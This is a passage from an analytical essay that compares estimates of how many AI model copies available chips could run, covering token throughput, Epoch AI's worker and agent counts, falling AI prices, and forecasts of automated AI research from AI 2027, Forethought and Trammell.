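The world could produce far more tokens per second than there are human AI researchers. Karnofsky concluded from this that AI could contribute more to research than people do while each token was still worth less than a second of a researcher's thought. The early copies would be mediocre or specialised, and would make up for it by working at length, splitting up problems and generating many possible answers. So 500,000 such copies might not do the work of 500,000 researchers.

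### The estimates in *Counting AGIs*

Davidson got his figure of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 by applying the 3D rule to about 10 trillion training tokens and a 115-day training run. He expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6, because he assumed each new model would have ten times as many parameters as the last and train on ten times as much data. The 3 trillion at the top of the essay's range also comes from Davidson, who used Karnofsky's method with inputs closer to Cotra's, dividing 10^36 FLOP by 10^16 FLOP per second.

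Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached about 100 million by assuming that better algorithms would keep the cost per token flat as models improved. His evidence was that GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 did at its release. Davidson put GPT-4 at about 500 billion active parameters, while Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion, which also favours Aschenbrenner's view over Davidson's.

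*Counting AGIs* adds several calculations. The table compares their results for 2030 with two from the 3D rule, for a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP over 100 days. Each copy produces 13.3 tokens per second, except in the brain-based estimate, which doesn't use tokens.

| Assumption | Copies in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Cost per token rises in proportion to training compute | 7,800 |
| Training data stays at 15 trillion tokens (3D rule) | 390,000 |
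| 100 million H100-equivalents run a model with 100 times GPT-4's parameters | 20 million |
| Training uses 20 tokens per parameter (3D rule) | 21 million |
| Each copy needs 10^15 FLOP per second, like a brain | 22 million |
| Cost per token stays at GPT-4's level | 6.1 billion |

The lowest number comes from scaling up GPT-3, which in effect assumes that a model in 2030 would train on only 300 billion tokens, an amount developers passed long ago. The highest number assumes that a model trained with 9,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 would cost no more per token. Two of the three results near 20 million rely on similar assumptions about how models grow, and the third depends on a very uncertain estimate of the brain, so their agreement is weak evidence.

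Dario Amodei's "millions of instances" is at the low end of these forecasts, although he expects each one to be much faster than a person. He called them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in 2024 and repeated the numbers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he adds that slow software or the physical world might limit the copies. He based his speed estimate on how quickly models read and write. A model that writes a page in 20 seconds produces about 33 tokens per second, nearly 30 times as fast as an average typist.

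The 3D rule roughly supports the claim. Amodei expected clusters of the necessary size by about 2027, and *Counting AGIs* puts that year's largest training run at 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP. With 20 tokens per parameter and a 100-day run, the cluster could produce 39 million tokens per second, enough for 1.2 million copies at the speed of Amodei's example. If "ten times human speed" refers to thinking rather than typing, each copy needs about 80 tokens per second, and the number of copies falls to 490,000.

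A commenter on *The Adolescence of Technology* suspected that Amodei pictures a single "country of geniuses" because he expects powerful AI soon, when there will be fewer chips to run it. Karnofsky's date of 2036 allows more time to make chips.

### Whether the training cluster would be free

A developer with a new model usually wants to start training the next one, and may not have enough spare chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies. If only a tenth of the cluster were available, the number of copies in the example would fall from 520,000 to 52,000.

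Epoch AI gives a reason to expect more than that. Developers can get the same performance from more training or from more computation when the model runs, and Epoch AI finds that they should spend comparable amounts on each. A developer that does so has about as many chips for running models as for training them, so the 520,000 copies could run while the next model trains. If training stopped, the number would double to 1.04 million.

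A reader of Karnofsky's post raised the related problem that a company might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run the copies. Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay as much again once it had succeeded, and that even if they didn't, computing would soon become cheap enough for someone else to afford both the training and the copies. His estimate therefore assumes total spending of twice the training budget, and some of the copies might have to wait until the second half of the money is available.

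### One cluster or the world's chips

The size of the training cluster may be a poor guide to the number of copies if the developer can rent other people's chips. One reader of *Counting AGIs* argued that a company able to turn computing power into skilled labour could outbid every other customer of the cloud providers. If two companies had such systems, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run AI workers whichever won. The essay assumed that rivals would keep a company from renting much more than it owned, and that a government project might avoid outside chips for security reasons.

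Counting a share of the world's chips instead of one training cluster changes the number of copies more than the question of spare chips does. By Finnveden's figures, a quarter of the world's chips at 50% utilisation could have produced 500 million GPT-4 tokens per second, enough for 50 million copies. That is about 170 times Davidson's figure of 300,000 for one training cluster.

The bidding argument is convincing for a system that can do any remote job. A model that can do only some of that work would run out of well-paid tasks sooner, and other users of the chips would then outbid its operators.

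### Models that reason at length

All these calculations count copies by the tokens they produce, and models now use many more tokens on hard tasks. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards reasoning that ends in a right answer, and then let them write long chains of reasoning before they reply. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2025 that this makes capable AI much more expensive to use. He compared the first reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that better reasoning at the same length brought a notable gain, but that most of the improvement came from thinking for longer, which adds to the cost of every task.

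If each copy needed 100 times as many tokens for the same work, the cluster in the example would still run 520,000 copies, but together they would finish only as much work as 5,200 did before. *Counting AGIs* considers penalties of up to 10,000 times, which would reduce its brain-based estimate for 2030 from 22 million workers to 2,200.

Early coding agents already used tokens on this scale. A comment on Finnveden's post reports that a leading agent used a median of 2.6 million tokens per fix on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. At 10 tokens per second, a copy would take three days to fix one bug. The cluster in the example could complete about 170,000 fixes a day if every token took as much compute as a generated one.

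A later reviewer on the *Before smart AI* page argued that longer reasoning can produce better thinking, not just more mediocre thinking in parallel. Finnveden replied that a long chain of weak steps could still count as mediocre thinking, even if the result is as useful as that of better thinking. He had predicted in his original post that early systems would need many more explicit steps than a skilled person. The reviewer also noted that leading models had sped up to around 100 tokens per second and that special hardware could run some at 1,000, though a cluster can run fewer copies at such speeds.

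Two things partly offset the extra computation that reasoning requires. First, reinforcement learning adds to the computation needed for training, because the model must generate practice answers before it can learn from them. If it takes as much computation as the rest of training, and the run lasts no longer, the cluster must be twice as large and can run twice as many copies. Second, developers can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or store the model's weights in a more compact format, and either lets the same hardware produce more tokens.

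The operator can also choose how long the copies reason. The same chips could run many copies that answer quickly or give a few difficult problems far more computation, and the better choice depends on what customers will pay for. Davidson allowed for this trade-off in a 2023 report on how quickly AI might advance. He expected that developers could get AI to do every task somewhat earlier by using enormous amounts of computation to run it, and that the first AI workforce would then be smaller than the human one.

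## Epoch AI's counts of digital workers and agents

Karnofsky and Davidson estimated the number of copies from the computing power used in training. Epoch AI has published two counts based instead on the hardware available to run trained models. In October 2025 it estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers. A year later it estimated that the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents on the most capable models, or nearly 2 billion on a cheaper one.

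### How many tokens OpenAI's models produced

For the 2025 count, Epoch AI divided the number of tokens GPT-5 produced in a day by the number that represents one person's working day. It estimated GPT-5's daily output in two ways.

One estimate starts from OpenAI's chips. Using press reports, the researchers put the company's total at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 1.4 million, and assumed that about 480,000 of them ran models for users. At 10^15 FLOP per second each, these chips could perform 4 × 10^25 FLOP in a day. The researchers used about 10^25, because chips that serve users reach only a fraction of their peak speed. They thought GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives

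10^25 / (1 to 6 × 10^11) ≈ 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day

The other estimate starts from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, and at that pace would have reached 4 billion by September. The researchers assumed 4,000 tokens per message. They added a quarter for customers who connect their own software to the model through its API (application programming interface):

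4 billion × 4,000 × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens a day

The two estimates together gave a median of about 19 trillion.

The figure of 4,000 tokens per message is open to doubt. It equals about 3,000 words, far more than most chat replies, so much of it would have to be hidden reasoning or text the model reads. Epoch AI's May 2026 article on computing supply cited data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The average query there had about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. If ChatGPT's messages had produced 800 tokens each, the usage estimate would fall to 4 trillion tokens a day.

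Epoch AI's researchers also found their result plausible after comparing it with Google's reported 35 trillion tokens a day. But the May article says Google's totals very likely include the tokens its models read. At eight tokens read for each one written, Google's models would have written only about 4 trillion a day. The chip-based estimate better supports the 19 trillion figure because it doesn't depend on message length.

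### From tokens to working days

A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, in an eight-hour day. If a token from GPT-5 were worth as much as a token of human thought, OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of about 80 million people.

The researchers also used results from METR, which tests AI models on software tasks that people have been timed doing. On these tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

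| Standard for one working day | Tokens | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR's tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR's tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI combined the two standards because the value of a token varies with the work. In translation, for example, GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. The published median is 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is close to the geometric midpoint of METR's range (7.6 million), so including thinking speed seems to have mostly raised the top of the interval.

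Seven million is more than three times the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer. But OpenAI was already using these chips to answer ChatGPT's users, and it would have had to turn those users away to deploy the whole workforce elsewhere. The researchers called their estimate speculative.

### The comparison with a brain

The same article compares this result with that of the older method, which divides computing power by the speed of a brain. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, 10^25 FLOP a day is enough for 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and says it is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate.

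That ratio is wrong by the article's own figures. Seven million is about 60 times 116,000, or 70 times the rounded number. A ratio of 500 would require 50 to 58 million workers, which is closer to the estimate based on thinking speed than to the published median.

Even a ratio of 60 overstates the difference, because it compares brains that run all day with employees who work eight hours. A brain uses 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP in eight hours, so the daily total is enough for about 347,000 eight-hour workdays, and the ratio falls to 20. With Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 FLOP per second, the brain method gives 3.5 million digital workers, half of Epoch AI's median. The disagreement between the two methods therefore depends mostly on the speed assumed for a brain, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

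### Agents on the memory shipped through 2027

Epoch AI's second count comes from a report by the researcher Jason Li. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) explains that high-bandwidth memory currently limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Li therefore used projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GB300s, Nvidia's leading chip in early 2026, could be built with it. He then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each could run at once. An agent here is one continuous session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

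Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the result as about 30 to 170 million agents on frontier models. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours a week as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. As before, one copy supplies the hours of 4.2 employees, so the more exact range is 33 to 171 million agents. Li and Bye compare this with an estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

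The estimate depends most on the choice of model. The lowest of Li's five estimates is 30 to 60 million agents, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The highest is 1.9 billion, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model. Those 1.9 billion agents would work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

Published benchmarks allow a rough reconstruction of the steps between memory and agents. NVIDIA ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at a required speed. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, the GB300 served 57.5 agents per chip. If Li used this result or a similar one, then

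1.9 billion / 57.5 ≈ 33 million GB300-equivalents

Each GB300 has about 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so the 33 million chips shipped would have about 9.5 billion gigabytes in total. Running 33 to 171 million frontier agents on them would mean between one and five agents per chip.

Epoch AI's May 2026 article supports a number of that size. Epoch AI estimated that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 500 million tokens per second from Kimi K2.6 when each request contains 128,000 tokens. At 35 tokens per second for each user, that is enough for 14 million agents, or about four per chip. The researchers first built a theoretical model of the chips, then corrected it against 111 real test runs because the model overestimated performance by a factor of five on average.

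Fewer agents may run than Li's count allows. Li and Bye note that slow construction of data centres could delay the use of some chips. Some memory may also never reach an AI chip. Epoch AI compared the supply of chip components in 2025 with the needs of four large chip designers and found that some memory was probably left over. Possible explanations include stockpiling in China and memory that went unused that year. The biggest uncertainty is probably the number of agents per chip, because the developers of closed models don't publish how large their models are or how much memory each session takes.

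### Why the second count is larger

Most of the difference comes from how much hardware each count covers. The count of 7 million covers only the share of one company's chips that ran models in 2025. The later count covers every chip that three years of memory production would allow, with none set aside for training. Epoch AI has also pointed out that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the leading developers, so adding a few rivals to one company's count wouldn't give a world total.

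By the reconstruction above, Li's count covers 33 million GB300s, about 70 times as many chips as the 480,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier count. Epoch AI rates a GB300 as equal to eight H200s for agents' work, so applying the same method to both sets of chips would make Li's count more than 500 times as large as the earlier one. Li's count is equivalent to the hours of 140 to 720 million employees, which is only 20 to 100 times the earlier count of 7 million.

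Li gets fewer workers from the same hardware because coding agents on large models need a lot of memory. The 2025 count considered only arithmetic and typical chat use, though it acknowledged in a footnote that long contexts would reduce how much of the chips' arithmetic capacity the models could use.

This gap is partly hidden because the two estimates define a worker differently. The 2025 count is based on how many tokens GPT-5 needs to finish a day's work, while Li's employee numbers compare only hours. An agent that writes 30 tokens per second produces 18 million tokens in a week. If it needs as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did on METR's tests, it does the work of 0.45 to 4.5 employees, and Li's agents would equal roughly 15 to 780 million digital workers. The lower end of that range is a tenth of the lower end Li published.

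Neither conversion accounts for work that the agents do badly. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities, on its own staff's tasks. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, according to its *Publications* page.

### How quickly the capacity grows

Li developed the Inference Performance Index to estimate how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, based on its memory, its connections to other chips and its arithmetic speed. Arithmetic speed alone is a poor guide to this number. Li applied the index to sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for agents had grown 4.6 times, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6 times.

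A Russian news article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes the method, which compares all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. The 90% interval for the growth is 4.2 to 5.1 times. Each request in the test workload has a context of 262,000 tokens already stored in the cache, and the model processes about 1,000 new tokens. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, made up 73% of the agent capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of the arithmetic capacity.

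The index measures what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI tested a GB300 with the model Kimi K3, the chip reached about half of the predicted output. This shortfall would halve any count of agents based on the index, but it wouldn't change the growth rate if older chips fell short by the same proportion.

The size of the advantage also depends on the workload. The index rates a GB300 at 8 times an H200, but in Nvidia's benchmark with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a GB300 supports 41 times as many agents (57.5 versus 1.4). This is probably because a large model's weights nearly fill a small server of H200s, leaving little room for the agents' caches. The 72 connected GB300s in a rack can share one set of weights.

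Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If sales keep growing at that rate, total capacity will go from growing 4.6 times a year towards growing 3.3 times a year. Newer chips will also contribute less to growth, because Nvidia's next product, the VR200, has only 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300 in the index.

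Longer hardware records suggest growth of three to five times a year. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that memory bandwidth, the combined speed at which the chips can read their memory, grows 4.0 to 4.5 times a year. For that figure, Epoch AI counts chips when they ship, which can be some time before anyone uses them.

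### How fast the price of AI is falling

Better software and smaller models can also increase the number of copies, because they let the same chips do more work. The price of AI reflects these gains, but also changes in hardware costs and developers' profit margins.

Stewart reports that Epoch AI's David Roodman and Luke Emberson found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance had fallen by 47% a quarter over the past three years. At that rate, the cost falls by a factor of about 13 each year (0.53^4 = 0.08). They also found that AI had become cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than lithium batteries.

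Roodman and Emberson chose a benchmark score and looked for the cheapest model that reached it at each date. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* gives the example of 81.25% on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. The price in this example is the cost of answering one question, which is a much shorter task than those that agents do.

How fast prices fall depends on the test and on the age of the capability. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the study used five benchmarks. Prices fell by 39–43% a quarter on game puzzles, or a factor of 7 to 9 a year, and by 50–52% a quarter on mathematics, or a factor of 16 to 19 a year. They fell by 66% a quarter when a capability was new, or a factor of 75 a year, and by 32% a quarter after two years, or a factor of less than five a year.

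The authors suggest that a developer can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Some of the early fall in price would then come from thinner profit margins, and wouldn't mean that a chip could run more copies. Developers may also tune small models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make the price of real work appear to fall faster than it does.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower price decline of 5 to 10 times a year across tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It also notes that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from using more expensive models. A customer who always buys the best model may therefore save little or nothing per task, even though last year's performance has become much cheaper.

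Recent prices show both effects. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens in 2025, and Epoch AI cites a price of $30 for GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. By then Kimi K2.6, which scored close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, cost $4. The price per token of GPT-5's level of performance therefore fell by a factor of 2.5 in about nine months, whereas a 13-fold annual decline would have cut it by a factor of nearly seven. This comparison covers only one pair of models and ignores how many tokens each needs to reach an answer.

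The same issue comes up in Ord's argument that reasoning models are expensive to use. In a reply, Epoch AI agreed that, for tasks a model can already solve, developers often get more from longer reasoning than from more reinforcement learning. But it argued that the extra cost may not last, because the price of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked at completed tasks rather than tokens. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a person. Redwood recalculated the trend after excluding models that cost too much compared with a person. Even under the strictest cost limit, the length of task that AI could complete doubled about every three months, so the progress did not depend on spending ever more relative to the cost of a person. However, models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks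 of a given length, which would make them look less expensive than they are across a full range of work.

These studies are evidence that the price of doing the same work is falling rapidly. They are much weaker evidence that the best agents will become cheaper, because each new model can take on longer tasks that use more tokens. Li's count holds the models of 2026 fixed, so it probably understates how many agents of today's ability the chips could run at the end of 2027. But if the new models are larger, the chips could run fewer of the best agents available by then than he estimates.

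### Shortage or surplus

In May 2026, Epoch AI expected a shortage of computing power. The newest Nvidia chips could produce up to 20 billion tokens per second from Kimi K2.6 on short requests, but only 500 million on requests of 128,000 tokens. Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, assuming that every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta. The chips could easily meet that demand if requests were short, but perhaps not if they were long.

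Demand was also growing much faster than supply, and Anthropic had already reduced some customers' quotas at peak hours. Epoch AI predicted that large models would become more expensive and that everyday users would move to smaller ones, which would soon match the best models of that spring.

Token growth may exaggerate the shortage, because much of the increase comes from agents that repeatedly read the same text. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that the seven-day average of token use on OpenRouter in August 2026 was 7.3 trillion for agents and 1.4 trillion for people, and that more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from the cache. Cached text requires little extra computation but still takes up memory. The memory maker Micron expects memory and storage shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028, with customers paying more than in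 2026.

Li and Bye raise the opposite possibility, that developers will have more agents than they can sell. They calculate that if only 20% of the computing power in Li's count did paid work at current API prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue has been growing about fivefold a year, and if this continues, it will reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. At current prices, 4% to 8% of the computing power would earn that.

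The upper revenue figure is twice the lower one, just as the upper estimate of 60 million Claude Fable 5 agents is twice the lower estimate of 30 million. If the calculation uses that model, 6 to 12 million agents would be doing paid work, and each would have to earn about $50 an hour for every hour of the year. Together they would work as many hours as 25 to 50 million full-time employees. Customers would therefore need to find enough work to occupy a quarter to a half as many people as there are knowledge workers in the United States, and pay about the hourly wage of someone earning $100,000 a year.

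Duane McMullen, a reader of the article, objected that API prices have been falling by about half every quarter. If they fell by 47% a quarter for the five quarters to the end of 2027, the same agents would earn only $110 to $220 billion. But to the extent that more efficient models cause the fall, the same chips could run more agents and recover some of the lost revenue. Whether they recover all of it depends on how strongly demand responds to price. A lower price raises total spending at an elasticity of 2.5, as in the earlier example based on Hanson's argument, but reduces spending at 0.5.

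The forecasts of shortage and surplus are compatible, because the May article compares growth in tokens while Li and Bye compare dollar amounts at list prices. If revenue grew fivefold and agent capacity grew 4.6 times, revenue per unit of capacity would barely change, so the growth rates alone don't predict a surplus. The difference between $1 trillion and $2.6 to $5.3 trillion arises mainly because developers would have to sell a fifth of all capacity at full price, and much of it now goes to other uses or sells at a discount.

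Delays could also close the gap. At fivefold annual growth, revenue would rise from $1 trillion to $2.6 trillion in about seven months and to $5.3 trillion in a little over a year, so there might be enough paid work for the chips if data centres opened that much later than planned. Developers would have to keep growing at a rate that, according to Li and Bye, no other company of their size has reached.

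## Copies used for AI research

Li and Bye warned that developers may soon have more agents than they can sell. A developer could also have its agents work on its next model. AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research, forecast that the leading company would run about a million copies for this purpose by the end of 2027. The copies would think 50 times as fast as people and use only 6% of the company's computing capacity.

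A company that keeps copies for research gives up revenue if customers are waiting for them. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed its finances in an S-1, the prospectus a company files before it sells shares to the public. From that filing, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.38 billion on compute for paying customers and at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use. Revenue was $16.3 billion, or $6.84 for each dollar of compute that served customers, and Anthropic said that demand exceeded the compute it had. At the same rate, selling the research compute would have brought in another $41 billion. Selling that much more would have lowered prices, but on the demand curve used earlier for Hanson's argument, the extra revenue would still have been about $18 billion,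 three times what that compute cost.

A developer gives up this income because a model's lead doesn't last. Roodman and Emberson found that prices fall by 66% a quarter while a capability is new, so a company that stopped improving its models would soon face rivals selling the same capability for far less. Research can also make every other copy cheaper to run. AI 2027 predicts that the leading company will delay releasing its best models in 2027 because they are so useful inside the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Developers are spending as if research is worth more than ordinary jobs, though some economists doubt that it is.

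### AI 2027's research workforce

AI 2027 starts from the world's stock of AI chips, which it forecasts will grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. The stock grows by a factor of 2.25 a year because chips improve by a factor of 1.35 and production rises by a factor of 1.65. Emberson's later estimate of 3.3 times a year suggests that this part of the forecast was too low. In the forecast, the leading company would use about 15 million of the 100 million.

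| Use of the leading company's compute | 2024 | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running research agents | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring the AI | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Customers get a smaller share of the compute, but the amount they get still grows from 75,000 H100-equivalents to about 2 million. Research agents get 6% of 15 million H100-equivalents, which the forecast rounds up to a million.

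The number of copies that fit on this hardware depends on how fast they have to run. AI 2027 supposes the company will have designed its own inference chip by 2027, as large as 60 H100s, with 17.8 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory that it can read at 720 terabytes per second. In early 2027 the model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes. Another 11 terabytes hold the caches of 440 copies, each with a context of 20,000 tokens. To write one token for every copy, the chip has to read all 16 terabytes, which it can do 45 times a second. A thousand chips can therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each.

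The company could make the copies faster by spreading each model over ten chips and running only ten sessions on it. The ten chips would read 5.3 terabytes for each step, at a combined 7,200 terabytes per second, so each copy would write 1,350 tokens per second. That is 30 times as fast as before, but the thousand chips would run only 1,000 copies, 440 times fewer, so total output would fall by a factor of 15. Most of the loss comes from reading the same 5 terabytes of weights for so few sessions.

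AI 2027 predicts that the company will choose something in between, running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 by the end of the year. The end-of-year figures are lower than the forecast's headline of a million copies at 50 times human speed. AI 2027 gives that speed as 500 words per second, so a million copies would produce 667 million tokens per second, while 600,000 copies at 430 would produce 258 million. The speeds agree if people think at Epoch AI's figure of 380 words per minute, which makes 430 tokens per second 51 times human speed, but the numbers of copies still differ. The lower figures are better to use because AI 2027 shows how they were derived.

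AI 2027's forecast of the number of research copies rests on two optimistic assumptions about technology. The first is that the special chip will be available. By AI 2027's figures, a million H100-equivalents made up of Nvidia's B200 chips would have 44% as much memory bandwidth as the same amount of computing power in special chips, enough for about 260,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. The second is that the best model will shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while its ability rises from that of a typical researcher to far beyond any person's. The research copies are supposed to make these improvements, so the forecast of their number partly depends on their success.

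The assumption about memory could be too low or too high. Coding agents already use contexts of 128,000 tokens, over six times as long as AI 2027 assumes. But AI 2027 assumes 25 gigabytes of cache per copy, which would hold about 750,000 tokens if each token took as little space as it does in Kimi K2.6, a much smaller model.

At the rate GPT-5 used tokens on METR's software tasks, 258 million tokens per second would match 0.9 to 9 million people working around the clock, or 4 to 39 million full-time employees.

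### Forethought's case for an explosion

The research organisation Forethought estimated that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide work on AI software, most of them outside the leading developers. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that automated researchers would soon greatly outnumber them. Forethought reasons, much as Karnofsky does, that the chips that trained a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at ten words per second, and that the number would be many millions a few years later.

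Forethought concedes that the first automated researchers might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But the computation needed for a given result has been halving about every six months, so the gap would shrink quickly. Forethought roughly guesses that, with so many researchers, each halving would take only a month or two.

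Progress speeds up from there only if the workforce grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. Forethought expresses this with a number r, which is how many times software doubles in effectiveness when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software also doubles the automated workforce on the same chips, so

time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2

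If r is 1, each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, but the workforce is also twice as large, so the pace stays constant. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Next doubling, compared with the last | Time for five doublings (32 times better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 31 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 10 months |
| 1 | The same | 5 months |
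| 1.4 | 0.82 times as long | 3.5 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 2.8 months |

Forethought takes most of its evidence on r from studies by Epoch AI, which compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought raises its estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for improvements that these studies miss. It then lowers it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and its argument assumes a fixed number of chips.

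That final range is too wide to show whether doublings would speed up. At the low end, five doublings take 31 months, about the same as at today's pace of one every six months. At the high end, they take less than three months, and each doubling is quicker than the one before.

### Trammell's limit on dividing the work

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks an estimate of r is not enough. A factory with twice the workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice. In research, however, a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell argues that more researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks, have people or AI do them at the same time, and combine the results.

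Earlier growth models allow for diminishing returns, so that doubling the researchers may raise the rate of progress by much less than double. But they still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. He therefore adds a ceiling:

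effective research = the smaller of (research inputs, the amount that can work in parallel)

Suppose a company runs 600,000 research copies but can coordinate only 50,000. The other 550,000 add nothing until the company finds better ways to organise the work. Trammell calls these methods parallelization technology. An example is the software Anthropic uses to let a team of agents share a project.

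The effect of AI taking over research depends on how fast these methods improve. If they improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, Forethought's argument holds unchanged. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but won't make it keep rising. An r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion in Trammell's model.

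Unlike a new human researcher, a new copy starts with everything the others know and needs no training, and all the copies can read the same code and experiment records. Trammell expects these advantages to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. But copies of one model think alike, a problem Hanson warned about with uploads. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, although developers may eventually be able to train more varied teams.

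Trammell's point that there is a ceiling on the number of useful copies is hard to dispute, but nobody knows how high it is. If it is above the millions of copies that chips could run in the next few years, it makes no practical difference yet. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which additional agents mostly repeat one another's work. His example of a problem is how to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible, which programmers already compete to do.

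METR (2026) used the NanoGPT contest to compare the costs of human and AI research. METR adds up what each side spends on tokens, experiments and labour to find the budget at which people become better value. It calls this budget the expenditure horizon. Each further 1% improvement by people cost very roughly $2,500 in labour. A research copy would pay for itself on this task if it found such an improvement for less, including the cost of its experiments.

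### Too few chips for experiments

AI researchers learn mostly by training models and seeing how well they do, so each copy needs chips to test its ideas. AI 2027 expects the company to use no more than a million H100-equivalents to run agents, because by then it would have plenty of labour but compute for experiments would be scarce.

According to the forecast, OpenAI had about 1,000 employees in 2024 and used about 10,000 H100s for research experiments, or about ten per employee. At the end of 2027, the leading company would have about nine H100-equivalents of experiment compute per research copy, but a copy that thinks 50 times as fast as an employee would have about a fiftieth as much experiment compute for each thought.

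The split between 6% for agents and 35% for experiments gives a rough idea of what another copy adds. Suppose research depends on agents and experiments as output depends on labour and capital in Hanson's growth model, and the company divides its compute optimally between them. The exponents then equal each one's share of their combined spending, about 0.15 for agents and 0.85 for experiments. Doubling only the number of agents would speed up research by 11%, compared with 80% for doubling only the compute for experiments.

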